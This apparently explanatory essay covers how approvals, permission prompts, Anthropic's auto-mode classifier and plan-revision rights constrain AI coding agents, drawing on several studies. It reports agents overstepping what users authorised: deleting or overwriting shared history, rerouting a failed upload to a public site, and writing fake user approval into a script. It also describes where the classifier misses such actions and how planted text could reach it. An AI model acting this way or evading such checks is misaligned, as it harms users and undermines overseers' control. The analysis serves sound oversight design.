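Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

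The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. Anthropic also published the result to justify a change to its own product. Low stakes alone don't explain why refusals fell during sessions, since the stakes stayed the same. The decline is consistent with fatigue, though testers who had already answered fifty prompts may have differed from the others.

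Users look harder at plans than at permission prompts, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents and 3% of the prompts. Claude presents a plan once, and it describes the whole approach, so users have more to object to. Rejecting a plan is also how a user asks for a different approach, so the 39% rate shows that people engage with plans but doesn't show that they find the dangerous steps.

### Software as the reviewer

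Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second model that reviews actions before they run. File reads and edits to the project's own files usually skip this review. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and later for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

The classifier treats whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of branches. By default, the classifier also blocks deleting a stored resource if Claude didn't create it during the session and the user didn't name it. "Remove the old previews" probably wouldn't authorise deleting p1, while "delete p1 and p2" probably would. In Grossman and Hart's terms, this default returns the residual rights over destructive actions to the user.

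Choices that look harmless stay with the executor. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so Claude might decide for itself what "old" means and archive p4, a step the team could undo. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), by contrast, describes a workflow in which the agent checks a plan for ambiguity before executing it and must ask the user about any unresolved consequential choice before starting work that depends on it. The agent does this checking itself, so it asks only about ambiguities it notices.

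When a parent agent delegates a task, its instruction takes the place of the user's message inside the subagent, so anything the parent requests looks authorised to the classifier. Claude Code therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, each action as the subagent works, and its full record before the parent reads the report. If the last review finds something suspicious, the parent still gets the report, with a warning attached.

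When a script in a dynamic workflow passes a prompt to a subagent, Claude Code marks the prompt as text that the script computed, and the classifier doesn't count it as the user's request. If Claude wrote a script whose prompt included "The user has approved deleting p1 to p5", that sentence wouldn't authorise the deletions. Without this rule, Claude could give itself permission by writing the approval into the script.

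These checks still let harmful actions through. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude went further than the user wanted, and it missed about nine (17%). In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. For example, it could treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to overwrite the shared history of the code. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4%.

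Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their mode, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

### Who may change the plan

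Approval covers the version of the plan that the reviewer read. In some systems, the executor receives that same version at every later step. PlanAhead does this because its planner writes only once.

In other systems, the acting agent can revise its own plan. The agent in *PreFlect* (2026) may replan whenever progress stalls or a step turns out to be infeasible. It works out why the plan no longer fits, writes a new one and resumes immediately.

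*Plan-and-Act* (2025) lets only the planner change the plan. After each of the executor's steps, the planner receives the current state and the earlier plans and actions, and writes a new plan. In one example, the first plan could only tell the executor to identify a project's top contributor and follow them. Once the executor had opened the list of contributors, the planner could put the name into the remaining steps.

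Oota and colleagues compared fixed plans with plans revised after each step, using software to enforce both. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with fixed plans first.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 55.6 / 63.3 | 55.0 / 66.2 | 51.5 / 55.0 |
| Mind2Web | 4.8 / 5.3 | 3.6 / 3.2 | 14.7 / 11.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 37.2 / 39.5 | 30.3 / 23.9 | 24.7 / 17.0 |
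| WebArena | 37.2 / 38.9 | 36.4 / 31.5 | 29.0 / 36.4 |

Revision scored higher in seven of the twelve comparisons, including all four with DeepSeek-V4, though some of the gaps are tiny. It helped every model on ALFWorld, where the agent has to find objects in rooms it hasn't seen. On the software bugs, it lowered Qwen's and Gemma's scores by six to eight points.

*ControlScope* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three levels of permission to revise an agent's program while it ran. A reviewer model could make no changes, edit only the data in the next tool call, or replace the rest of the program. In all three conditions, the agent still wrote new code whenever a piece of code finished, so the plan could change even under the strictest condition.

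On 20 file-handling tasks, the program solved 13 when run without revision. When the agent could replace the rest of the program, it solved 15 or 16 if the reviewer reasoned at length and 10 to 13 if the reviewer answered quickly. Some replacements clearly helped. One program read student records one by one and hit the 100-call limit, while its replacement read them in batches and finished after 28 calls. On 585 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, 414 were solved without revision and 416 with full revision, which also used more calls. On 134 household tasks, full revision lowered the number solved from 134 to 127.

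Reviewers sometimes interrupted repairs that were working. In one failed run, 49 of the 71 replacement programs would have completed the task if reviewers had then left them alone. But keeping only the first revision didn't help. Across 23 runs with at least one replacement, it fixed no failed runs and made three successful ones fail, because some repairs needed a later correction.

### How revision undoes a precise plan

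Ning and colleagues kept the agents' permissions fixed and measured task completion. Their levels rank revisions by how much of the program changes, which is a poor guide to how much harm a revision can do. In the web shop, for example, changing one argument from p1 to p9 would archive part of the live shop.

The count of permitted courses can be extended to include revision. If R is the set of plans that the reviser may put in place of π, including π itself, the courses of action become

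C_R(π, s) = ⋃ C(π′, s), taken over all π′ in R.

The four-line loop makes two calls, which archive p1 and p2, and leaves the executor only one course of action. The table shows how many end states become possible when someone is allowed to revise the loop, assuming every edited call names a deployment the tool accepts.

| Right to revise | Credentials to archive or delete any deployment | Tool that archives only the team's own previews |
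|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| The argument of each call | 55 | 28 |
| The whole plan | 59,049 | 128 |

By editing the arguments, a reviser can archive any one or two of the ten deployments, which makes 10 + 45 = 55 possible end states. A reviser that can replace the whole plan can do anything the permissions allow, however precise the loop is. An executor with that right has the same range as under an advisory plan.

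The effect on security is just as large. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) criticises defences in which an agent writes a high-level plan and then picks one action at a time, because the agent is still planning while it reads untrusted content. The same problem arises if the loop fails and a model reads the notes on p1 before rewriting the loop. The original loop ignored those notes, but a stranger's note can influence the new version.

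An agent can revise its plan badly without any outside interference. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an upload to a company drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt. The task hadn't changed, but the new route would have let anyone read the report.

Checking actions one at a time can miss an unsafe change to the plan if every step is permitted. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to find out why a deployment failed. The agent is permitted to select a new version of the software and to direct production traffic to it. One revised plan has someone review the version before the traffic moves, and another omits the review. Both plans contain only permitted actions, but the second exposes customers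 to unreviewed software. The paper therefore suggests checking a new subgoal when the agent proposes it, before any traffic moves.

Some systems limit which part of the plan can change. *Plover* (2026) describes an agent for graphical interfaces that divides its plan into executed steps C and remaining steps U. Each update must leave the executed steps as they were:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ.

The planner can't rewrite the record of what happened, and because it is separate from the executor, changes appear in the plan, where a person can review them. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) sets the same limit in a prompt, which a model may fail to follow. Neither version restricts what the remaining steps may do. The web shop could add a rule that the executor may drop a preview from the approved list without asking, but needs new approval to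 add one or to delete where the plan says to archive.

### Information and control

The executor usually sees the current state of the shop, but the planner often doesn't. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that real authority should then pass to the executor, no matter who formally approves the plan.

Ning and colleagues tested how the information given to a reviewer affects its use of the right to replace a plan. In 17 matched situations, one reviewer received only the program and its earlier history, while another also received the latest results and the values in the pending call. The better-informed reviewer replaced the plan nine times and the other three times, but each version completed 12 of the 17 tasks. The sample is too small to rule out a modest gain from the extra information.

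How much more the executor knows also depends on the design. *Plan-and-Act* gives the planner the current state after every step, so the executor knows more only briefly. Auto mode deliberately keeps its classifier less informed than the agent it checks. In Claude Code's requests, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not tool results or the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the results so that text planted in them couldn't reach the classifier, and the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade it to make a bad decision. When the engineers put both back, the classifier did worse on their test of overeager actions.

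In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior approves what her subordinate proposes. The classifier, however, can refuse without losing much, because Claude learns that the action was blocked and can look for another way. An approver can weigh harm against benefit, as a planner does before it leaves a choice open. If the executor is right 90% of the time and the approver knows nothing more, the approver should refuse whenever the harm from a mistake would be more than nine times the benefit of a correct action. A party that knows less can therefore keep control over irreversible actions if it has a veto and loses little by refusing.

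As a result, if the user never mentioned a particular job number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a query or made it up. In the web shop, it would have no information showing that p3 belongs to another team. Claude Code fills one such gap by checking what uncommitted work exists before running a command that would discard it, and showing the result to the classifier. Ordinary software supplies this information, so the agent can't present it favourably. The web shop's archive tool could similarly attach the owner and the date of last use to every request for approval.

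A veto only rules actions out, so the executor still chooses what to try after a block. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the web shop's tool can archive only the team's own previews, the executor can't archive p3 or the live shop, even if it knows more than the planner. But the executor still decides which of the seven previews to archive, unless another check covers that choice.
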